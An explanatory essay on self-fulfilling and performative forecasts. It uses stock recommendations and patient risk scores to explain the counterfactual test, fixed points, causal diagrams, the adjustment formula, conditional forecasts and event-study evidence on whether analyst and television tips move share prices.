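# Self-fulfilling stock recommendations and patient risk scores

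## What is a self-fulfilling forecast?

A self-fulfilling forecast is one whose publication or use makes the predicted outcome more likely. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts for about a century, and machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020. People usually judge forecasters by what happens, so a forecast that helps cause its own outcome will look good even when the reasoning behind it was poor.

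Suppose a stock analyst publishes a "buy" recommendation. Some readers act on it, their orders push the price up, and a week later the shares are 3 percent higher. The analyst looks right. The analyst may have noticed something good about the company that other investors would soon have found out anyway, or the readers' buying may have caused the whole rise, and the price chart would look the same in both cases.

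Another example is a patient in a coma whose neurological tests point to a "poor outcome", meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Because of this prognosis, the doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The prognosis has come true, and nobody will ever learn whether the patient would have woken up. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, by King and Mertens, describes this case and points out that nobody in it needs to be careless or ill-intentioned. The doctors know what they are doing and want to spare the patient something worse.

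### The counterfactual test

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely than it would have been had the forecast stayed private, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. In a self-defeating example from the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a traffic service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. If publication doesn't change how likely the outcome is, the forecast only informs people.

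Suppose the shares had a 50 percent chance of rising that week without the analyst's recommendation and a 60 percent chance with it. The recommendation was then self-fulfilling by ten percentage points. A forecast can be self-fulfilling and still turn out wrong, because it only has to make the predicted outcome more likely.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, applied much the same test to beliefs. For example, one could change what a teacher believes about a pupil and see whether the pupil's results change. Biggs also required that at least some of the people involved misread the order of events and think the belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, which people know they follow because everyone else does. The condition seems too strict for medicine, though, because the doctors in the coma case understand that their decision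 will settle the outcome.

King and Mertens break the process into four elements: someone treats the forecast as credible, someone uses it, the thing being forecast can be affected by that use, and the forecast outcome happens because of it. A recommendation that nobody believes does not meet the first condition. Credibility need not rest on evidence. People also rely on forecasts because the forecaster has a reputation, because others are relying on them, or because a procedure calls for a forecast and one is available.

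Using a forecast can change the outcome it predicts or only how people measure that outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may just mark the same essay more generously. Expectations can affect a judgement such as "poor outcome" in this second way more easily than a share price, which leaves little room for interpretation.

King and Mertens also count as self-fulfilling some prophecies that fail the counterfactual test. They call a prophecy "transformative" if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and only these pass the test. They call it "operative" if it produced the outcome but something else would have done so anyway, as when a careless bonfire starts a forest fire that lightning would soon have started. The coma patient's prognosis was operative if the patient would have died even on full life support, and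 transformative if the patient would have woken up. The test is therefore stricter than their definition and better suited to judging what difference a forecast made. It is also harder to apply because, as they concede, it is often easier to see that a forecast brought something about than to know what would have happened otherwise.

Their main complaint is that self-fulfilling forecasts hide mistakes. They imagine two police captains who receive the same daily forecasts of crime hotspots. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, the patrols record more crime there, and after a month the forecasts look accurate. The other captain rotates different officers through the hotspots without patrolling them more heavily, notices that the forecasts do not match the crime figures, and looks for the fault. In the coma case, even a diligent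 check fails, because when doctors withdraw life support after every bad test result, no patient survives to show that the test was wrong.

### From bank runs to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome being forecast.

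The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" came twenty years later, from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton observed that predictions can ruin a bank, although they cannot alter the orbit of Halley's comet. The prophet will then cite the bank's collapse as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error". Merton required the belief to be false at the start, but the counterfactual test does not. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but does not discuss it further.

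In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, formally answered Morgenstern's pessimism. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a number a forecaster could publish that would still be correct after everyone had reacted to it.

Machine learning came late to self-fulfilling forecasts because its standard theory assumes that a model's predictions cannot affect the source of its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their opening example is a bank that estimates a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They called predictions that influence their own target "performative". The term includes predictions that become inaccurate through their own effects as well as those that fulfil themselves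 (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey).

### Forecasts that match their own effects

A numerical example illustrates the 1954 result. Suppose a forecaster states that an event has probability p, and that once people have heard the forecast and reacted, the true probability is 0.1 + 0.5p. A forecast of 60 percent produces a true probability of 40 percent. If the forecaster then changes the forecast to 40 percent, the true probability drops to 30 percent. The only accurate forecast is 20 percent, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.5p. A forecast that matches the outcome it produces is called a fixed point.

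Now suppose people react against the forecast, so that the true probability is 0.4 − 0.6p. (Above a stated two-thirds the formula would go negative, so take the true probability there as zero.) Solving p = 0.4 − 0.6p gives 0.25. Here is what happens to a forecaster who starts at 0.6 in each case and keeps restating whatever the true probability last turned out to be:

| Round | Forecast if the response is 0.1 + 0.5p | Forecast if the response is 0.4 − 0.6p |
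|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.376 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 0.223 |

The first column moves steadily towards 0.2, and the other alternates above and below 0.25, getting closer each time. Both settle because the true probability moves by less than the forecast does. If it moved by more, the corrections would overshoot further each time, although the fixed point would still exist. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this for models that a company repeatedly retrains on data shaped by their own predictions. Retraining settles if the data respond mildly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved.

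A self-defeating forecast can still be correct. Suppose the true risk is 0.4 − 0.6p when the published forecast is p, and 40 percent when there is no warning. If a forecaster publishes 25 percent, the true risk becomes 25 percent. The forecast is correct, and publishing it has lowered the risk by 15 percentage points.

A fixed point must exist if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument for this as a pencil exercise. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. At a forecast of 0 the outcome is on or above the diagonal, and at a forecast of 1 it is on or below it. A line drawn between those two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch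 the diagonal, and the point where they meet is a fixed point.

Even when a self-fulfilling forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far the public will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

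### Accurate and still undesirable

A risk score is the estimated probability of a health outcome for one patient. One of the two measures of accuracy that matter for risk scores is discrimination, which is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

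Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. Predictions can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUC, or the reverse. A doctor who quotes every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Halving every good estimate would ruin a doctor's calibration without changing the AUC. Both measures compare scores with outcomes that occurred after people had reacted to the scores.

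A forecaster at a fixed point is calibrated but can sometimes still reduce its average error, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows, with numbers added here. Two groups of people have a 70 and a 30 percent chance of some event when the forecaster states 50 percent for everyone. Any other forecast moves a group's true chance in the same direction, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50. The fixed point is to state 75 and 25 percent. But a forecaster who exaggerates, stating 83 and 17 percent, gets true chances of about 77 and 23 percent and a slightly smaller average squared error (0.183 against 0.188). The error is smaller because the exaggeration moves the true chances closer to 0 and 100 percent, which makes the events easier to forecast.

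*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends this to cases where the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose the true probability is one point above the stated one when the stated one is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. No fixed point exists, because the response jumps at 50 percent. Such jumps are common in practice, for instance where school counsellors give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off. Perdomo's solution is to randomise, stating 50 percent half the time and very slightly more than 50 percent the other half. One forecast is a point too low and the other a point too high, so the errors cancel in any check that does not separate the two nearly identical numbers.

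Perdomo proved that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that are calibrated in this sense, however abruptly people respond, provided the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the characteristics used to make them. This is a strong answer to Morgenstern. But in the example, the event now happens half the time, the forecasts explain none of the variation in it, and their squared error, about 0.25, is the largest any forecast could have there. Stating 0 percent would make the true chance 1 percent and stating 100 percent would make it 99 percent, with a squared error of 0.01 in both cases. These two forecasts are equally accurate, but if the event is a heart attack, the second would make one almost certain.

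So somebody has to decide which outcome is wanted, and they can't use accuracy to decide. Warnings of illness should usually be self-defeating, because the aim of predicting a medical condition is often to prevent it (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). Suppose a score puts a group of patients at a 40 percent risk of a heart attack, they start taking medication, and 25 percent of them have one. The score now looks badly calibrated, and the better the medication works, the worse it looks. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" in cases like this. A forecast that specifies the treatment, such as "40 percent without medication", avoids the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

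Self-fulfilment is sometimes welcome too, as when a hopeful prognosis leads to more rehabilitation for a patient and so a better recovery. When a recommendation causes a share price to rise, people who already own the shares benefit, but anyone who buys at the top loses out if the price then falls back.

### One price, many patients

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person or share under a particular action, whether or not anyone takes that action. The coma patient has one potential outcome with life support and another without it, and the doctors see only one of them. The counterfactual test also compares potential outcomes, with publication as the action. Nobody can observe the same week both with and without the analyst's recommendation.

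Researchers can avoid this problem with patients by treating similar patients differently at random and comparing the groups. This works because each patient has a separate score, which mostly doesn't affect other patients' health, although competition for intensive-care beds is an exception. Biggs describes an example from research on the placebo response. Patients who are already on a drip receive a painkiller, some openly and some without realising it, and the difference in their pain measures how much believing they are being treated adds to the drug's effect.

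All investors face the same share price, including those who never saw the recommendation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar distinction between 1950s economics, in which one central forecast moves the whole economy, and machine learning, in which many separate predictions each change one person's behaviour. Investors also react to one another, whereas one patient's arteries don't react to another's. In the investment bubbles Biggs describes, early purchases lead others to buy, the later buyers' money pays the early buyers' returns, and those returns attract still more buyers.

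Nobody can give half the investors a different price, so Biggs suggests looking for episodes in which the belief was plainly false. After the First World War, Charles Ponzi promised Boston investors a 50 percent return in 45 days from trading international postal coupons. He never tried to make the trade, so any returns came from later investors' money.

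## How do causal diagrams separate informing from influencing?

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. A forecast can influence its outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from the forecast to the outcome. Without such a chain, the forecast only informs people, however accurate it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces these diagrams with a gas grill, part of which looks like this:

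- gas knob → gas level → flame → cooked meat

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, or at least its probability. The knob affects the meat through the gas and the flame, which are called mediators because they lie on the route from a cause to its effect. The arrows don't show how large an effect is, or whether it is an increase or a decrease. By leaving out an arrow straight from the knob to the meat, whoever drew this diagram is claiming that the knob affects the meat only through the gas and the flame.

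Two variables can also rise and fall together when neither affects the other. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which both go up in hot weather:

- ice cream sales ← hot weather → violent crime

Closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime, and this common cause confounds the comparison by making the sales look as if they caused the crime. The path from ice cream sales to crime through the weather is a back-door path. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, define this as a path that remains after deleting every arrow pointing away from the supposed cause.

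### A recommendation and a risk score

The diagram for a stock recommendation needs three lines:

- news → recommendation
- news → price
- recommendation → orders → price

The first two lines form a back-door path, because news about the company affects both what the analyst writes and what investors will pay. The third line is the recommendation's influence. Without the arrow from recommendation to orders, the analyst's "buy" calls would still tend to come before price rises but would not cause them.

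Researchers disagree about how strongly analysts react to news. Altınkılıç and Hansen's *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions* (2009) found that analysts typically upgrade a share after good news and downgrade it after bad. Rice Business describes a 2015 study by Ramesh and colleagues in which only 28 percent of revisions matched the company news they followed. The other 72 percent could still have been reactions to news from elsewhere, such as a competitor's results, so the back-door path is hard to rule out.

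Some recommendations report something the analyst discovered. When readers trade on it, the price moves. This counts as influence in the diagram, just as it does when readers buy blindly, and the diagram can't show whether the new price is closer to what the company is worth.

A risk score has two routes to the outcome:

- patient characteristics → score
- patient characteristics → outcome
- score → clinician's treatment → outcome
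- score → patient's beliefs and behaviour → outcome

The same arrows can describe a self-fulfilling score, like the coma patient's prognosis, or a self-defeating one. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a high readmission score prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The two routes can also work against each other in a single patient. Someone at high risk of a heart attack might be given a statin and then feel safe enough to stop exercising. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, the score would fail the counterfactual test even though it had changed both the treatment and the behaviour.

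Most hospitals need one more arrow, from patient characteristics to treatment, because doctors look at their patients as well as at the score.

### Unrolling a loop

Loops are common in forecasting. For example, stock prices and recommendations affect each other. Causal diagrams can't contain loops, so they show a variable once for each point in time. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, writes such a loop as Y₀ → A₁ → Y₂. In the stock example, this might be Monday's price → Tuesday's recommendation → Wednesday's price.

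Risk scores go round a longer loop, because the outcomes of one year's patients become the training data for the next model:

- first model → first scores → treatment → outcomes → second model → second scores

Suppose 30 percent of a group of heart patients return to hospital within a month, and the first model gives the group a score of 30 percent. Nurses telephone every patient whose score is above 20 percent, and readmissions in the group fall to 15 percent. The second model, trained on those outcomes, gives the group a score of 15 percent, so the nurses stop calling and readmissions return to 30 percent. Each model describes its training data correctly but is wrong about the patients it is used on. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining may never settle when the response to the score is this abrupt.

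In this example, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes, while the mix of patients stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this concept shift. A covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients without a change in that relationship, as when a new triage system alters which patients turn up.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) calculates how much error concept shift causes when one forecasting model replaces another. In the simplest case, the error is the strength of the forecasts' influence multiplied by the difference between the two models' forecasts. Suppose each extra point of forecast risk adds half a point to the true risk, and the two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 points. Predictions based on the relationship between characteristics and outcomes under the old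 model will then typically be off by 5 points under the new one. The error is zero only if the forecasts have no influence or the two models agree.

### Seeing a forecast and setting one

An investor who sees a "buy" recommendation can infer that there was probably good news. If somebody published "buy" regardless of the news, the recommendation would no longer be evidence of good news. Pearl and his co-authors write the probability of a price rise as P(rise | buy) in the first case and P(rise | do(buy)) in the second. The "do" marks a variable that somebody has set, rather than left to take its value in the ordinary way.

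Suppose there is good news about a company in half of all weeks. Analysts say "buy" in 80 percent of the weeks with good news and in 20 percent of the others. Without a "buy", the price rises with probability 0.7 if there is good news and 0.3 if there isn't. Publishing a "buy" adds 0.1 in either case. Over 1,000 weeks, the expected results are:

| | Weeks | Price rises | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
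| Good news, "buy" | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| No good news, "buy" | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Good news, no "buy" | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| No good news, no "buy" | 400 | 120 | 30 |

The price rises after 360 of the 500 "buy" calls (72 percent) and in 190 of the other 500 weeks (38 percent), a gap of 34 percentage points.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether to publish "buy". This removes the arrow from news to recommendation and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The Stanford entry calls this "breaking the arrows" into a variable. In its grill example, someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, which cooks the meat without moving the gas knob. Under the coin toss, good news is equally common with and without a "buy". The price rises after 60 percent of "buy" calls, the average of 80 and 40, and in 50 percent of the other weeks, the average of 70 and 30.

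So publication causes 10 of the 34 points, and the other 24 come from the news. Good news adds 40 points whenever it occurs, and it accompanied 80 percent of the analysts' "buy" calls but only 20 percent of the weeks without one.

Nobody has to toss a coin if the news is on record. One can take the rise rates after a "buy" separately for weeks with and without good news, and average them according to how common good news is in all weeks:

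P(rise | do(buy)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

The same calculation, called the adjustment formula, gives 0.5 for weeks without a "buy". Seeing a recommendation differs from setting one only in how the two rates are weighted. The 72 percent comes from weighting the same rates by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of good and other news among "buy" weeks.

Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In a textbook example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 78 percent of the patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 83 percent of those who did not. But women recovered less often than men and were more likely to take the drug. After adjustment for sex, the figures are roughly 83 percent with the drug and 78 percent without. Stock recommendations could mislead in the same way. If an analyst tended to issue "buy" calls on shares that were already in trouble, most of those calls might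 be followed by price falls, even if publishing them left prices higher than they would otherwise have been.

The variables to adjust for are those on the back-door path. Adjusting for others as well can hide the recommendation's effect. Someone who compared only weeks with the same volume of buy orders would find that the 10 points had vanished, because the recommendation affects the price through those orders.

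### Why ordinary data often hide the influence

The calculation above worked because the analysts sometimes said "buy" without good news and sometimes kept quiet despite it. If they had said "buy" whenever there was good news and never otherwise, the price would have risen in 80 percent of the weeks with both and in 30 percent of the weeks with neither. The news might account for 40 points of that 50-point difference and publication for 10, or either one might account for all 50. These explanations all fit the records perfectly, and more weeks of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them.

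Many risk scores come from a formula that gives the same score to every patient with the same recorded characteristics, so nobody ever observes how such a patient would have fared with a different score. These scores violate what epidemiologists call positivity, the requirement that every value of the supposed cause must have been possible for each kind of person.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, one can't recover the influence of forecasts from data collected under a fixed formula, even with a record of every forecast. Using census data on people's incomes, they simulated forecasts that influenced the outcomes, then trained a second model to predict outcomes from both people's characteristics and the forecasts. When the original forecasts came from a simple linear formula, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to the forecasts. Once they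 replaced that formula with a very different one, the second model did worse than a model that didn't use the forecasts.

### How to recover it

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which recorded forecasts do reveal their own influence.

The most dependable way to separate informing from influencing is to use randomness in the forecasts. If a hospital adds a little random noise to each score, similar patients get slightly different scores, and any systematic difference in their outcomes is due to the scores. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy. In the simulations, even a small amount was enough. But researchers can learn only about forecasts that the noise could have produced. Moving a 10 percent score up or down by two points gives no direct evidence of what would happen to a patient who was told 60 percent. Random forecasts can also be unacceptable.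 For a lender, they would mean random interest rates, which regulators do not currently allow.

When a forecast is reported in a few categories, its influence can be measured without any randomness in the forecast. Suppose a clinic labels patients "high risk" if their estimated risk is 20 percent or more. Patients at 19.9 and 20.1 percent are nearly identical, but only the second group gets the label. If outcomes jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason, provided nothing else changes abruptly there. This method, called regression discontinuity, is standard in economics and measures the label's effect on patients near the cut-off. Applying the result to a patient at 60 percent requires assuming that the label adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

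The third situation arises when the forecasting formula is more complicated than the direct link between characteristics and outcome. Suppose the direct effect of age on some outcome is a straight line, but the forecast includes age squared. Any curve in the relationship between age and the outcome must then have come through the forecast. If the forecast contains 2 × age² and the outcome contains 1 × age², each point of forecast adds half a point to the outcome. The mathematics is sound, but it requires knowing beforehand that the direct effect is a straight line, and that the forecast's effect is proportional to the forecast and adds to the direct effect. Few doctors would be confident of either, which makes this the least trustworthy of the three situations.

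All three depend on a diagram in which the forecast affects only the outcome, each person's outcome depends only on that person's own forecast, and no unrecorded variable affects both. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that car navigation doesn't straightforwardly fit this pattern. Sending other drivers down a road changes how long your own journey takes. Stock recommendations have a similar problem if a "buy" on one company draws money away from its rivals. An analyst may also know things that researchers have no record of, whereas the inputs to a computed risk score are usually recorded. The method therefore suits risk scores better than stock recommendations.

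Another approach is to assign forecasts entirely at random, as in a drug trial. Gower-Winter and Krempl (*Actions Have Consequences*, 2026) propose doing this before anyone trains or deploys a model, then comparing the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test. They point out that the same comparison with an expert's forecasts would prove nothing, because the expert chose the forecasts by looking at the cases.

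They also give a formula for how many cases this takes. For the stock example, where the true rates are 60 and 50 percent, the minimum is about 190 per group, though a study of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take around 390 per group. For an effect of one percentage point, 51 against 50 percent, the minimum rises to about 19,200 per group. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group failed to reveal influence reliably when the two rates were nearly equal. They also assume that a forecast affects everybody the same way. If a high score motivated half the patients and discouraged the other half, the groups could have identical averages and the test would miss the influence.

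An experiment like this is feasible for a film recommendation, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to let doctors tell patients made-up risks of death. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines who receives a forecast or when. Examples include the timing of a stock tip on television and an outage that cuts investors off from a chatbot.

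### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecaster may not need to measure how a forecast influences people if it can be worded so that the influence no longer matters. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that give a separate probability for each way people might respond.

Their example is a Covid-19 forecast. Suppose policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50 percent, and suppose an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above 50 percent then leads to distancing and no outbreak, while a forecast of 50 percent or less leads to an outbreak, so no single probability is right. But a forecast of "an outbreak without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever the policymakers decide.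 Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures separately for several scenarios of future emissions.

In the diagram, the forecast affects the outcome only through distancing:

- forecast → distancing → outbreak

Distancing separates the forecast from the outbreak, meaning that once we know whether distancing happened, the forecast adds no information about the outbreak. Boeken and his co-authors proved that, given only the diagram, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditioning variables separate the two in this way, blocking every path from forecast to outcome. Unlike Simon's argument from the 1950s, their proof does not require a response without jumps.

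A risk score that is conditional on treatment ("40 percent without medication, 25 percent with it") blocks the route through the clinician but leaves open the route through the patient's beliefs and behaviour, so the forecast would have to be conditional on those as well. The theory also assumes that the response falls into distinct categories. Medication often does, but buy orders are a quantity. Even if they are sorted into "heavy" and "light", a recommendation can still change the amount of buying within the "heavy" category.

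Hidden confounding between the response and the outcome also breaks the separation. Suppose half the patients are frail, which doctors can see but the model's data doesn't record. Frail patients have a 60 percent risk of dying and the others 20 percent, and the treatment has no effect. If the score is low, doctors treat only the frail patients, and 60 percent of those treated die. If the score is high, they treat everybody, and 40 percent die. The score has changed the death rate among treated patients just by changing who gets treated. Boeken and colleagues extend their results to forecasts that use patient characteristics, but this would help only if frailty were one of the recorded characteristics. They concede that the separation may be hard to justify in practice.

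Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, paying people for accuracy may not produce it. In another of their examples, retold here with doctors, one treatment works for 50 percent of patients and another for 25 percent, and a doctor chooses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25, because a 50 percent chance is the hardest to predict. A forecaster who claims that the better treatment works only 20 percent of the time gets the doctor to use the worse one, and has an expected error of about 0.19. Nobody will notice the false claim, because the forecast for the treatment the doctor used was correct.

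One proposed remedy is to reward the forecaster for how well the patients do and add an accuracy bonus too small to make steering the doctor worthwhile. The other is to compare each forecast with the observed success rate over several patients and subtract the part of the error due to chance, so that the forecaster isn't penalized for harder predictions.

Separation would also simplify the retraining loop. Boeken and colleagues show that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, a single round of retraining then produces forecasts that are correct and stay correct. In the readmission example, the second model would predict a 30 percent risk without a telephone call and a 15 percent risk with one, and further retraining would leave those estimates unchanged. This works only if every response still happens some of the time. If nurses telephone every patient in the group, nobody can check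 the 30 percent figure, just as nobody can check the coma patient's prognosis.

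## Do stock recommendations move prices or only report news?

Some recommendations do move prices, and the best evidence comes from a television show whose host tips shares after the stock exchange has closed. Recommendations from brokers' analysts are harder to judge. Most have no detectable effect on the share price, and researchers dispute how much of the average effect is due to the analyst rather than to news that was already out.

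A "buy" recommendation can raise a stock's price in two ways. Readers may learn something from it about what the company is worth, which is the information explanation. Or their orders may push the price up without anybody learning anything, which economists call price pressure. Most shareholders aren't looking to sell right away, so a rush of buyers has to offer more to get shares.

The usual way to tell information from price pressure is to see whether the price change lasts. If investors learned from a recommendation that a $20 share was worth $21, the price should rise to $21 and stay there. If the rise came only from pressure, the price should drift back to $20 once the buying stops and other investors sell. A share that jumps to $21 and settles at $20.30 suggests a mixture, with about 30 cents of the rise due to information and 70 cents due to pressure.

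This test can mislead. A false takeover rumour also makes a price rise and then fall, even though buyers thought they were acting on information. Price pressure can also last for months if betting against the share is expensive, and the price may not fall all the way back, because a higher price sometimes helps the company itself.

### How an event study works

An event study uses other shares to estimate how a share would have moved without the event, then subtracts that estimate from its actual movement. The difference is called the abnormal return. If a share rises 4 percent on a day when comparable shares rise 1 percent, its abnormal return is 3 percent.

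"Comparable" usually means companies of similar size with a similar ratio of accounting value to stock-market value. Loh and Stulz (2009), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, also matched shares on their returns over the previous year, so that a share on a winning streak was compared with others on a winning streak. Another method, the market model, fits a straight line to the share's past returns:

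expected return = α + β × market return

A share with an α of 0 and a β of 1.5 should fall 1.5 percent when the market falls 1 percent. If the share falls 4 percent instead, its abnormal return is −2.5 percent.

For a period of several days, Loh and Stulz compounded the share's daily returns (R) and those of its comparison group (B), then took the difference:

abnormal return = (1 + R₁)(1 + R₂)(1 + R₃) − (1 + B₁)(1 + B₂)(1 + B₃)

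The last step is to average over many recommendations, because a single share is too noisy. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, it varies by about 3.5 points over three days (2 × √3), and the share would have to move nearly 7 points before a standard test could distinguish the move from chance. An average over 400 such shares has a standard error of less than 0.2 points, so a test could detect an effect of half a point.

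The noise grows over time, so it is much easier to detect a jump than to find out whether it lasted. After 50 trading days, the same share typically varies by 14 points, and the average over 400 shares has a standard error of 0.7 points. An average overnight jump of 3 percent would be unmistakable, but ten weeks later it would be hard to tell whether 1 percentage point of that jump remained or none.

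Averaging doesn't remove confounding by company news, since analysts often issue recommendations in response to that news. Loh and Stulz cite earlier findings that 12 to 13 percent of recommendations come in the three days around a quarterly earnings announcement. If analysts spread their recommendations evenly over the year, the figure would be 4.8 percent.

### What analysts add to the news

Loh and Stulz started with 196,854 recommendations by American analysts from 1993 to 2006, each compared with the same analyst's previous rating. Over three days, the average abnormal return was 2.7 percent for a one-step upgrade and −3.8 percent for a one-step downgrade. A few very large reactions pulled these averages away from the medians, which were only 1.5 and −1.8 percent.

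They then tried to remove every recommendation that coincided with company news. They dropped those issued around earnings announcements, after the company had given earnings guidance, or on days when several analysts changed their recommendations at once, since something had probably happened to prompt them all. The average reaction became smaller but did not disappear.

Loh and Stulz also asked how often an investor watching one company could have noticed the effect. Only about 10 percent of the remaining changes came with a price move that stood out from the share's usual ups and downs, and in more than a third of cases the price moved in the wrong direction. If recommendations had no effect, about half of the prices would move the wrong way and about 5 percent of the moves would stand out by chance. Recommendations therefore do affect prices on average, but the effect is usually too small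 to notice.

One big reaction came on 1 November 2007, when Meredith Whitney of CIBC World Markets downgraded Citigroup. The bank's shares fell between 6 and 7 percent, and its chief executive quit within days. Yet other analysts had downgraded Citigroup in the weeks before, in reports with similar content. Loh and Stulz suggest that an analyst can occasionally change how investors think about a company as a whole. In line with this, they found that recommendations were more likely to have a visible effect if they came from a star analyst or went against the consensus.

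They also assume that a recommendation that moves the price immediately must have revealed something about the company. The Citigroup case makes that doubtful. Whitney's standing may have persuaded investors to take seriously an argument they had ignored before, which would count as information of a kind. Or it may simply have brought in more sellers. Price changes over a three-day window can't separate these two explanations, because the price would fall at once in either case.

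Altınkılıç and Hansen doubt that the average recommendation moves prices. When they excluded revisions that came soon after company news, the average remaining revision produced no statistically significant price reaction within the day.

That conclusion depends on knowing exactly when the analyst spoke. Bradley, Clarke, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Are Analysts' Recommendations Informative?*, compared the times in the standard database of recommendations with those on newswires and found that the database was systematically late. If an analyst upgrades a share at 11:00, the price jumps by 11:30, and the database records the upgrade at 13:00, a researcher using the database will see a price rise followed by an upgrade, and no reaction afterwards. Bradley and colleagues found that prices moved by about 2 percent in the half hour after an upgrade or downgrade when they used the newswire times,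 but the same recommendations appeared to have almost no effect when they used the database times.

This is a good answer to the claim that prices don't react to analysts. It doesn't rule out that news an hour earlier prompted the analyst to write, and half an hour is far too short to see whether a price move reverses. So the corrected times support the view that analysts move prices, but can't show how much of the movement reflects information.

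### Tips after the closing bell

*Mad Money* is an American television show on which Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, recommends shares. It airs at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange has closed, so little else happens between the closing price and the next morning's opening price besides his recommendations.

*Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009) examined Cramer's first-time "buy" recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. Among the 331 for which an overnight return could be calculated, the shares' returns were on average 3.38 percentage points higher than those of comparable shares, which added about $56 million to a company's market value. The gap was 6.69 points for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67 points for the largest fifth. Price pressure would produce this pattern, since a given amount of buying moves a thinly traded share much further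 than a heavily traded one. But the pattern might also arise because a tip contains more information about a small company that few analysts follow.

The timing of the price rise is stronger evidence that the recommendations move prices. In after-hours trading, the prices of Cramer's picks jumped between 6 and 7 p.m., while he was on the air. They had barely moved beforehand, even during the hours when the show was usually taped. If earlier news had caused the rise, prices would likely have risen before the broadcast.

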